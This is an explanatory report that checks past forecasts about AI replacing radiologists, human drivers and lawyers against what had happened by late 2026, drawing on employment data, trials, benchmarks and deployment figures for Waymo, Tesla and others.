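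It is less clear that AI has had the same effect. The population is ageing and more Americans have health insurance, so the number of scans would have grown without AI. If AI had made reading fast enough to draw in extra patients, results should be arriving sooner. Instead, the time Medicare outpatients waited for a scan to be interpreted roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024, according to research that the imaging company Harrison.ai cites in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026). That looks more like a shortage of radiologists than a rise in demand caused by faster reading. Payment rules and malpractice insurers' terms also protect jobs, since both favour having a doctor read every scan.

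### Hinton's reply

In May 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The part about image analysis fits the prediction that deep learning would "do better", but it doesn't fit the rest of the talk. Hinton also compared working radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. That comparison and the advice to stop training people are about the occupation. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton said his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who took a job just interpreting scans and never talked to people. This helps explain the mismatch, because it suggests that in 2016 he thought image analysis was more or less the whole job.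 In the same interview he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave elastic demand as one reason.

If the forecast meant that AI would take over reading scans, it was "wrong on timing", even with the ten-year allowance. In 2023 Hinton moved the date, predicting that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. That forecast can't be proved wrong until 2033 or 2038. In 2025 he expected a radiologist and AI together to do most image interpretation within a few years. By June 2026 he expected AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists perhaps advising on a few tricky cases, but he gave no date by which this could be proved wrong.

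Hinton correctly predicted that AI would do a growing share of image analysis, but employment of radiologists rose instead of falling. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer radiologists in future, he said he didn't know for sure.

### Reports without a radiologist

In Europe, the law has begun to allow AI to work alone on some scans. On 2 September 2026 Vara announced that its software had received CE certification, which permits sale in the EU, for reporting some mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them (TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026)). At least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't classify as clearly normal (AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*). Vara calls the product the world's first of its kind, but that claim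 applies only to mammograms, because a tool called ChestLink won EU clearance in 2022 to read chest X-rays without a radiologist (*Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*).

PRAIM gives some idea of the risk of leaving mammograms unread when AI tags them as normal. Vara's software tagged 262,055 mammograms as normal, 57% of the total, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. In Eisemann and colleagues' model, if nobody had read those mammograms, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back for more tests. But the 45 include only cancers that radiologists noticed at the time, and any that both they and the software missed would have appeared later.

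Vara's system also monitors its own results at each site and returns the site to full human reading if those results move outside set limits. Vara has authorisation for unsupervised reporting, but routine use is still some way off. The company doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately and acknowledges that some programmes' guidelines don't yet permit it. In Germany's programme, where Vara is most widely used, a binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read every mammogram.

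American developers are working on a different task, drafting the whole report. Older tools mark a spot on an image for the radiologist to describe, while the new ones use generative AI to examine the entire image and write up many findings at once. Three companies received the FDA's "breakthrough device" designation for such software in 2026: Cognita in March, Aidoc in June and Harrison.ai in November. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) describes Cognita's designation as reportedly the first for generative AI in radiology.

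A breakthrough designation gives a company more frequent contact with the FDA and a faster review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*), but it does not allow the company to sell its product. In June 2026 radiologists could use these drafting tools only in approved research studies, and Harrison.ai said in its November announcement that the FDA had not cleared its software. The company adds that only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received authorisation. That figure includes recently designated devices that have had little time to gain authorisation, so the eventual share should be higher.

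These tools also have technical problems. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiology researcher who has evaluated more than ten such models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. They also sometimes report things that aren't there. Checking them is difficult because a draft can mention thousands of different findings, and a company can't test each one. Still, in a small study by Harrison.ai, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the time.

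The FDA has cleared at least one narrower product. In August 2026 it authorised a DeepHealth tool that reads breast ultrasound images and generates a report, according to Healthcare Dive. The radiologist keeps control of the final assessment, as with all three of the drafting tools awaiting authorisation. If these tools succeed, each radiologist could report more scans, but hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew more slowly than each radiologist's output.

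### Are rules the main obstacle?

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes that regulation keeps hospitals from replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a forum in March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* reports that he proposed having AI read mammograms and X-rays first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. Two other hospital chiefs supported him. One, David Lubarsky, said that when his system's AI gives a negative result for a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

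In PRAIM, doctors found about 62 cancers for every 10,000 women screened, so a machine that called every mammogram normal would be wrong only about 62 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure of three in 10,000 is far better, but it isn't close to perfect, and it comes from one hospital system's experience, not a published trial.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, said that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The German results make that hard to believe for clearly normal mammograms, at least as a general rule. But they don't support Katz's claim about a "great deal of radiologists", because mammograms are a small part of radiologists' work and nobody has produced comparable evidence for most other scans. The reduction in work in MASAI also came largely from dropping the second reader, but American hospitals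 usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

Everyday use is also evidence against rules being the main obstacle. American radiologists can already choose from about a thousand authorised products, yet roughly half of radiologists use none. Regulation can't explain why they don't use these tools, but it does help explain why hospitals don't let AI work alone, which is a narrower and more convincing version of Katz's claim.

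Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned whether the savings would be worth the trouble (AuntMinnie's *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back over claim AI could replace radiologists*). Radiologists' labour accounts for less than 1% of the system's $9.2 billion annual budget. Replacing every radiologist with free software would save less than $92 million a year, compared with an expected deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

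## What became of the forecasts of driverless cars?

A hospital can start using AI while radiologists keep checking its work, but a taxi with nobody at the wheel has to drive safely without such checks from its first day. Carmakers and technology companies promised driverless taxis for around 2020, but at the end of that year only a few suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, had them. Service later grew fast, and by late 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in about 15 American cities.

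### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car never needs a driver to take over, but it may work only in a set area or in good weather. A level 5 car has no such limits.

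Waymo's taxis are usually classed as level 4. The software Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is level 2. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) notes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that no company had claimed to have reached level 5 by January 2026.

Many forecasters promised "fully autonomous" cars without specifying a level of automation. The phrase could mean a taxi confined to part of one city or a family car that would go anywhere in any weather. According to Brooks, people originally pictured the family car, and "self-driving" later came to mean a taxi service.

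### What the industry promised

Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, keeps a 2017 list of twenty predictions about driverless cars by major executives. By January 2026 eighteen of the dates had passed, and by his reckoning none of the predictions had come true, even late. The list is not a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate the industry's overall failure rate.

Nissan said in 2013 that it would have self-driving cars ready for sale by 2020. In 2016, BMW promised a fully automated production car by 2021, and Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by the same year. The start-up nuTonomy, which was testing taxis in Singapore, planned a driverless service there by 2018 and in ten cities by 2020. All four companies missed their dates. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

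Brooks doesn't count a taxi service as driverless if remote staff sometimes help the cars. A more lenient judge might accept a forecast that driverless taxis would exist somewhere by 2025, but would still reject the forecasts by Nissan, BMW, Ford and nuTonomy, because each company was forecasting its own cars.

### Musk's dates

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has been giving dates for self-driving cars for more than a decade. These are some of the best known.

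| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Miss |
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Miss |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Miss; Tesla had none until 2025 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin in June 2025 with nobody in the car | Service began that month, with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat |
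| October 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025 | Miss; Musk cut the target to about 60 in November |
| December 2026 | Driverless software that works everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Open |

Tesla eventually removed the employees from its robotaxis. Its safety statistics for driverless service start on 22 January 2026, and *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running with no staff on board. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) gives 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and more than a million by 3 September. By December the total had reached 10 million, with service in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese motoring site 新浪汽车. Tesla reports no injuries up to 18 October, though the cars had driven too little by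 then to establish how safe they are.

Musk's newest forecast is unusual because it includes a probability. On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). The forecast's Brier score, which can range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), will be 0.0001 if he is right and 0.98 if he is wrong.

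Musk forecast that Teslas would be able to drive themselves worldwide in 2027, but added that availability would depend on regulators, according to the Austrian magazine trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026). This is a forecast of capability, so the software could work in a country where nobody is allowed to use it. Musk did not say what test would show that it works. Even in the United States, Tesla is in a dispute with the road safety regulator over the Cybercab, its taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, because federal rules generally require a foot brake. Manufacturers can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles, but Tesla did not apply and instead certified the car as compliant itself.

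### From demonstration to ten cities

Driverless taxis took many years to develop, and the companies that started first did not all survive.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2007 | Six cars finish a mock city course in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone through Austin in a Google car |
| November 2017 | Waymo announces tests near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat |
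| October 2018 | California gives Waymo the state's first permit for driverless testing |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts a paid service near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix's suburbs |
| June 2022 | California lets Cruise, owned by General Motors, charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco at night |
| August 2023 | California lets Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour throughout San Francisco |
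| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's driverless permits after an accident |
| June 2024 | Waymo opens its San Francisco service to everyone |
| December 2024 | General Motors closes Cruise's taxi business |
| February to April 2026 | Waymo reaches ten cities |

The last date is a range because Waymo served six metropolitan areas when it announced new funding in February (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*) and, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, 11 cities in April.

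The deployment lag depends heavily on which event counts as the demonstration.

| Demonstration | Lag to public driverless service | Lag to ten cities |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA contest, 2007 | 13 years | 18 years |
| Solo ride in Austin, 2015 | 5 years | 10 years |
| Tests near Phoenix, 2017 | 3 years | 8 years |

The 2015 ride is the best starting point for measuring the lag. The Google car carried a member of the public on ordinary streets with nobody who could take over, whereas the DARPA cars drove on a closed course with no passengers. But one short trip does not show that a company can run driverless cars repeatedly, so someone who wanted that evidence could reasonably start from 2017. The lag for driverless cars can be anywhere from three to eighteen years depending on the starting event, so a quoted figure is hard to interpret unless the forecaster names the event.

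### Technology or permission?

Until 2020 the main obstacle to driverless cars was technology. Arizona asked companies for little more than an assurance that their cars could obey traffic law and stop safely if something failed. Although no regulator required it, Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its taxis there for almost two years after the paid service began.

Permission mattered more in California, where companies needed approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until nearly three years after it had opened to the public near Phoenix. San Francisco is also harder to drive in, with steep hills and crowded streets, so Waymo spent some of that time on engineering. California's permits therefore delayed Waymo by at most three years, and probably by less.

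The DMV suspended Cruise's permits because of a technical failure and the way the company handled the aftermath. In October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Brooks writes that the company was "not entirely forthcoming" about its operational and safety problems. Soon after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. The suspension started Cruise's decline, but its owner, General Motors, gave up the business on commercial grounds, citing the time and money that further growth would need. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

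Tesla's delay in Austin was also mainly technical. Texas required no special permit for driverless cars when Tesla's service began there in 2025, yet the company kept an employee in each car. Elsewhere Tesla faced both technical and regulatory obstacles. Musk had wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of that year, but Brooks believes that Tesla could not get permits for any of them, even with staff on board.

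In 2026 Waymo met both problems again. In August the Public Utilities Commission approved service across 18 California counties, far more territory than Waymo could serve at once. But on 11 November the DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways because they had driven into work zones, which the agency called "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city, having already halted them for more than two months earlier in the year. The DMV imposed the ban because of a technical failure to recognise roadworks, which a different regulator could not have fixed.

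### Growth after the delay

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. FutureSearch lists 250,000 in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March, ten times the May 2024 figure. Hong quotes the company as saying that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. By February 2026 it had given just over 20 million in total, so roughly three-quarters of them came in 2025. Projecting the 2022 numbers forward would have missed nearly all of this growth.

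The number of cities also rose quickly. At the start of 2026, Waymo promised to add five cities that year, doubling its total to ten. It passed that target by April and was in 15 cities by late October, with 15 more listed as "up next". In one week of October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage across five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Once the cars can drive safely in several different cities, preparing for another mostly requires mapping, testing, depots and permits.

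Waymo has still been too optimistic about its own growth. In February it spoke of expanding into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, but by late October it had added nine. It also set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of the year. With the year almost over, FutureSearch considers that highly unlikely. In mid-November a spokesperson put the weekly total at "over half a million", the same description the company gave in March. FutureSearch estimates from the growth in miles and vehicles that the real figure is between 550,000 and 700,000.

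California publishes better data than Waymo does. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier. The third quarter as a whole had 3% fewer rides than the second, probably because Waymo's freeway service was still suspended until the end of July.

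Miles driven rose 18% over the same quarter, to 33.3 million. Cars carried no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Some were on their way to collect a passenger, but most of the increase came from cars with no ride assigned. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or been preparing to open new areas. Anyone scoring a deployment forecast by miles would have recorded strong growth, although use fell slightly that quarter.

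Counts of vehicles are less certain. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) adds up Bloomberg's estimates to get at least 3,800 cars in September, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo's safety recalls in November covered 4,488 cars. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is almost certainly too high. It assumes 1.4 million rides in the San Francisco area, which would leave hardly any of California's total for Los Angeles, even though Los Angeles has three-quarters as many cars.

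Other American services are much smaller than Waymo's. In January 2026, Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles with no steering wheel. Tesla's cars have covered 10 million driverless miles to date, less than a third of what Waymo's cars covered in California in one quarter.

The Chinese technology company Baidu is Waymo's closest rival in scale. In August 2022 it received permission to charge for driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, two months after Cruise received permission in San Francisco. By the end of October 2025 Baidu's Apollo Go service was giving more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, the number Waymo had reported that April. The two companies reached this scale within about six months of each other under very different regulators, which suggests that the timing depended more on the state of the technology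 than on either country's rules. Rules within each country still decided which cities came first.

Driverless rides are not yet routine. In late 2024, autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US rideshare trips. Waymo's weekly rides have grown three- or fourfold since then, so the share is probably about 1% now. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected 20% by the end of 2030, which would require the share to slightly more than double every year. The median superforecaster expected 8%, which would require growth of about 70% a year. Waymo's national growth in 2025 was well above both rates, but if the national share grew at California's latest rate of 50% a year, it would reach only about 5% by 2030.

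### Scoring the sceptic

On 1 January 2018, when enthusiasm for self-driving cars was near its height, Brooks published his own predictions with dates attached and promised to review them every year until 2050. They include these four about driverless taxis in American cities.

| Milestone | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 | Arguable |
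| Ten major cities | No earlier than 2025 | Reached in early 2026 | Correct |
| Fifty of the hundred largest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo lists 15 cities | Open |
| One major city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the service area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | Miss by about eight years, if remote help is allowed |

A "no earlier than" prediction is easy to get right, because it counts as correct even if the milestone arrives decades after the date or never. Brooks also predicted, for example, that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. He was right, but he would have been right if he had said 2019, too. His predictions deserve the most credit where the event came soon after the date he gave.

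On that basis Brooks's ten-city prediction is excellent. Waymo reached ten cities about a year after the earliest date he gave, whereas nuTonomy's forecast of ten cities by 2020 was six years too early, even if Waymo's service counts. In 2018 Brooks also expected driverless taxis to be cars that people would drive at other times. Waymo's cars are not used that way, but this doesn't make his prediction wrong, because he said only that such taxis would not arrive before a certain date.

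Brooks's fifty-city prediction looks likely to hold, although the count depends on what qualifies as a city. Waymo's Phoenix service covers parts of Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, which are all among the hundred largest American cities. Counting municipalities instead of metropolitan areas would bring Waymo closer to fifty, but it would still have to grow extremely fast in 2027 to prove Brooks wrong.

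Brooks was much less accurate about when the technology would work in a single difficult city. If any company's service counts, Ford's date of 2021 was closer to what happened in San Francisco than Brooks's date of 2032. He also underestimated Tesla. In January 2026 he described the Cybercab, its taxi without a steering wheel, as "years away from any realistic deployment", but it began operating in Austin that September, only in a mapped area. Like the forecasts of AI capability since 2022, his forecasts were too low on what systems could do, but they were far more accurate than the industry's on the speed of deployment.

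### Does remote help count?

Brooks denies that his forecast for the 2032 milestone was wrong. He agrees that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he described, but argues that it isn't driverless because people in a control centre help the cars when they get stuck. In his view, a level 4 car was supposed to need no such help.

Waymo's staff answer a car's questions or suggest a path while the car continues to drive, whereas a remote driver would steer and brake from a distance. Brooks himself says such help differs from a driver taking back the wheel. SAE's standard has treated remote driving and remote assistance as separate since 2021. It defines assistance as advice to a vehicle that is already operating without a driver, so a level 4 car may receive it. Tesla's staff go further and move stuck cars remotely, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder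 meeting* (2026).

Brooks reports a belief that cars need help every few miles. The California data that Hubbard analyses show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about one every 200 miles. That is fewer than one per car per day if Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in the state. Hubbard puts the rate at about four stops per 100 rides, but many of those must have happened while the car was empty. If stops were spread evenly over all miles, a passenger would experience about one stop every 50 rides. The count may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving, so the true rate of contact could be higher.

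Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. The service depended on human help that day, even though each car needed little of it. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

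Even so, remote assistance is not a sound defence of Brooks's 2032 prediction. Nobody checks each of a Waymo car's decisions before it takes effect, so this is unsupervised use, and Brooks's wording in 2018 did not exclude occasional advice. The phrase "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" gives him a better defence. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and found that the app set the pickup point and the cars rarely brought him right to his door, so a judge who took "arbitrary" literally could leave the prediction open. But Waymo's service is much closer to Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis, which Brooks used as his comparison in 2018, than to his easier milestone for 2021, which involved marked stops like those for buses.

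Remote staff matter more for the economics. Besides staffing its control centres, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and other people clean and charge the cars. A taxi driver does all of this as part of the job. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's costs separately, but the division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard found that remote-assistance stops rose in line with mileage, at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, counting miles driven without passengers. Unless that rate falls, a fleet that drives ten times as far will need remote assistance ten times as often.

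## What became of the forecasts that AI would replace lawyers?

Most of the well-known forecasts that AI would replace lawyers fall due between 2027 and 2038, so nobody can judge them yet. Many lawyers now use AI as an assistant, but the number of American lawyers and paralegals was still growing in 2024. American and British lawyers can start using a new AI tool on the day it goes on sale, because no regulator has to approve legal software first. The main legal requirement is the lawyer's own licence, and the licence holder is responsible for the work.

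### What the forecasters said

The forecasts with specific dates come from the consultancy Deloitte, the Law Society (the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales), and the heads of two AI companies, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Microsoft AI's Mustafa Suleyman. The bank Goldman Sachs estimated exposure, the share of work that AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

| Forecast | Terms | What it predicts | Due |
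|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2016 | 39% of UK legal jobs (114,000) have a high chance of automation within 20 years | Exposure | 2036 |
| Law Society, 2017 | New technology will mean 67,000 fewer full-time legal jobs than there would otherwise be | Substitution | 2038 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | AI could automate 44% of US legal work | Exposure | No date |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Substitution | May 2030 |
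| Suleyman, 2026 | AI will fully automate most of a lawyer's computer work in 12 to 18 months | Use, or possibly capability | August 2027 |

Deloitte forecast the loss of 114,000 jobs over twenty years, according to Legal IT Insider's *Deloitte Insight*, so the forecast is still open. Logue's *Civil Needs Unmet* says Deloitte expected the jobs to go by about 2020, which would make the forecast look as if it had failed. Deloitte did give 2020 as the date of a "tipping point" for law firms. It also predicted that the profession would be "radically different in 10 years", according to Legal Futures' *Law firms that fail to change “no longer sustainable” after 2020*. Those ten years ended in 2026, but Deloitte gave no measure of "radically different", so the prediction can't be scored.

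The Law Society's figure of 67,000 fewer jobs is measured against the employment otherwise expected in 2038, not the current level. The Law Gazette explains that faster productivity growth would leave employment that year 20% lower than it would otherwise have been. If 67,000 is 20%, there would otherwise have been about 335,000 full-time jobs, and the forecast is for 268,000, compared with 291,000 in 2016. The implied fall from 2016 is therefore about 23,000 jobs, a third of the headline number.

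Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used a US government database that breaks occupations into work activities. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the 39 activities, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and then weighted each occupation's tasks by importance and complexity. The 44% for law therefore depends on their assumptions about what AI would be able to do, and they said the timing was hard to predict. They also assumed that AI would probably replace a job only if it could do at least half the work, and would otherwise help the person doing it. Law's average is just below half, though some legal occupations may be above it. Newspapers reported the 44% as a share of legal tasks, legal work and even legal positions.

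Amodei's forecast is about jobs, and he named law among the affected professions (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He later gave the BBC the example of first-year associates at law firms, who review a lot of documents (NDTV). He said AI "could" do this, without giving a probability. By May 2026 he was emphasising the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases the total amount used (Fortune, 2026). If that holds for legal work, law firms might still need as many people even with AI doing most of each task.

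Suleyman's forecast has the earliest deadline. In February 2026 he made a forecast about capability, predicting "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He then said that AI would fully automate most of the work people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, and named lawyers first among those affected, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Read literally, this second prediction is a forecast of unsupervised use. At the time, lawyers were still trying AI on specific tasks such as document review, with marginal gains in productivity, according to Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*.

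Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI may lead to a smaller and better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it (Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*). Richard Susskind, who published *The Future of Law* thirty years ago, goes further and argues that the need for human judgement won't stop AI from taking on most of a lawyer's role (Rose (2026), in *Susskind*).

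### From the bar exam to legal research

The first famous demonstration, GPT-4 passing the bar exam, came sooner than the researchers behind it expected. In December 2022 Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, and a colleague found that an earlier GPT model failed the exam, which is the test for a US law licence. Katz thought it quite possible that a language model would pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months. Results released about three months later showed that GPT-4 had passed every part, including the essays (Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning*). It scored 297, above the highest pass mark in the country, 273 (Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*).

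OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 had scored better than about 90% of candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed that this ranking depended on an unusually weak comparison group. The ranking was close to figures for the February sitting in Illinois, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July.

| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on essays |
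|---|---|---|
| February candidates | Near 90th percentile | Not given |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4 still passed, because its score of 297 is above the pass mark regardless of who else took the exam. But the last row is the fairest comparison with working lawyers, and by that comparison GPT-4 performed like an average new lawyer overall and did poorly on the essays. Exams also leave out much of what lawyers do, so researchers have since turned to tasks from legal practice.

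The testing company Vals AI published its first comparison of AI tools and lawyers in February 2025. AI did better at summarising documents and answering questions about them, while lawyers did better at editing contracts and researching company filings (Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*). In October 2025, Vals AI reported a second test, which used 200 American legal research questions supplied by law firms. The four AI products averaged 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI averaged 69% (Vals AI's *VLAIR*). Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

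The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer depended on context or on weighing sources against each other. The marking may also have favoured AI, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost points for leaving things out. Suppliers could withdraw their products before publication, which tends to remove poor results. Even so, ordinary products did at least as well as one firm's experienced researchers on most of the questions.

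*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and found weaker performance. It gave 413 questions written by practising attorneys to 13 language-model agents, which could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and all its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions fully correct, although it scored 85.4% with partial credit. Most failures were substantive, such as omitting a statute or a controlling case.

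No lawyers took this test, so it doesn't show whether they would do better or worse than 42.9%. They too might miss one of the roughly nine requirements in a typical question. The result matters more for supervision, because a lawyer has to check every answer if fewer than half are complete and nothing shows which ones. The models date from February to June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Averaged across models, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law. The low score in family law is unfortunate because divorce and child custody are among the problems people most often face without a lawyer. *LexRubric* (2026) also found clear room for improvement on legal tasks in Chinese, although the strongest general models could handle many questions and beat most models built specially for law.

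### What happened in practice

Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly. The American Bar Association's technology survey found that 30% of lawyers used AI tools in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research products, found that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI in early 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. These figures don't show how much of the work AI did or whether lawyers used it routinely, since someone who asks a chatbot for one draft letter a month may count as a user. Both surveys are also now old for such a fast-moving market.

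Employment has grown too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 792,500 lawyers' jobs in the United States in 2016 and 864,800 in 2024, a rise of 9%. Jobs for paralegals, who do much of the routine work that forecasters expected AI to take first, rose from about 285,600 to 376,200, or 32%. These totals can't show whether firms would have hired even more people without AI, and they end before the agents tested in 2026 existed. The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026) reports that the bureau's latest projection is 5% growth in lawyers' jobs by 2035, and predicts that AI will affect paralegals more. The bureau's projection is itself a forecast, so it isn't evidence that Amodei is wrong.

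The best-documented failures are invented citations. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported instances worldwide of practitioners filing AI-assisted documents with invented citations or faulty legal analysis. Not all of these led to a penalty, and the count leaves out any that went unnoticed or unreported. Specialist products reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Drozdov and colleagues cite research in which commercial legal tools gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries.

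American courts already had a rule that lets federal judges punish lawyers who don't take reasonable steps to verify the facts and legal authorities in what they file. The rule applies whether an error came from software or a junior colleague. Lawyers can use AI freely, but they risk punishment if they don't check its work.

Companies that sell legal software directly to the public must also comply with consumer protection law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming this without evidence, and the FTC finalised the order in early 2025. The case concerned advertising and did not settle whether software may give legal advice.

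### Who may give legal advice?

Most American states have laws against the unauthorised practice of law, which forbid anyone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to another person's situation. Breaking them is a crime in some states. The laws are meant to protect people from bad advice, but they also keep cheap help from people who would otherwise have none. In *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI* (2025), Bibas, a federal appeals judge, cites surveys in which nearly 30% of Americans' legal needs go unmet. He wants states to license less qualified helpers, as medicine does with nurse practitioners, and to experiment with AI.

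Debt collection shows how the laws work. More than 70% of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond, and many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for replying, but one box is for invoking "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. The charity Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the order because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. Anyone offering an AI tool that explained the same form could face the same risk of prosecution.

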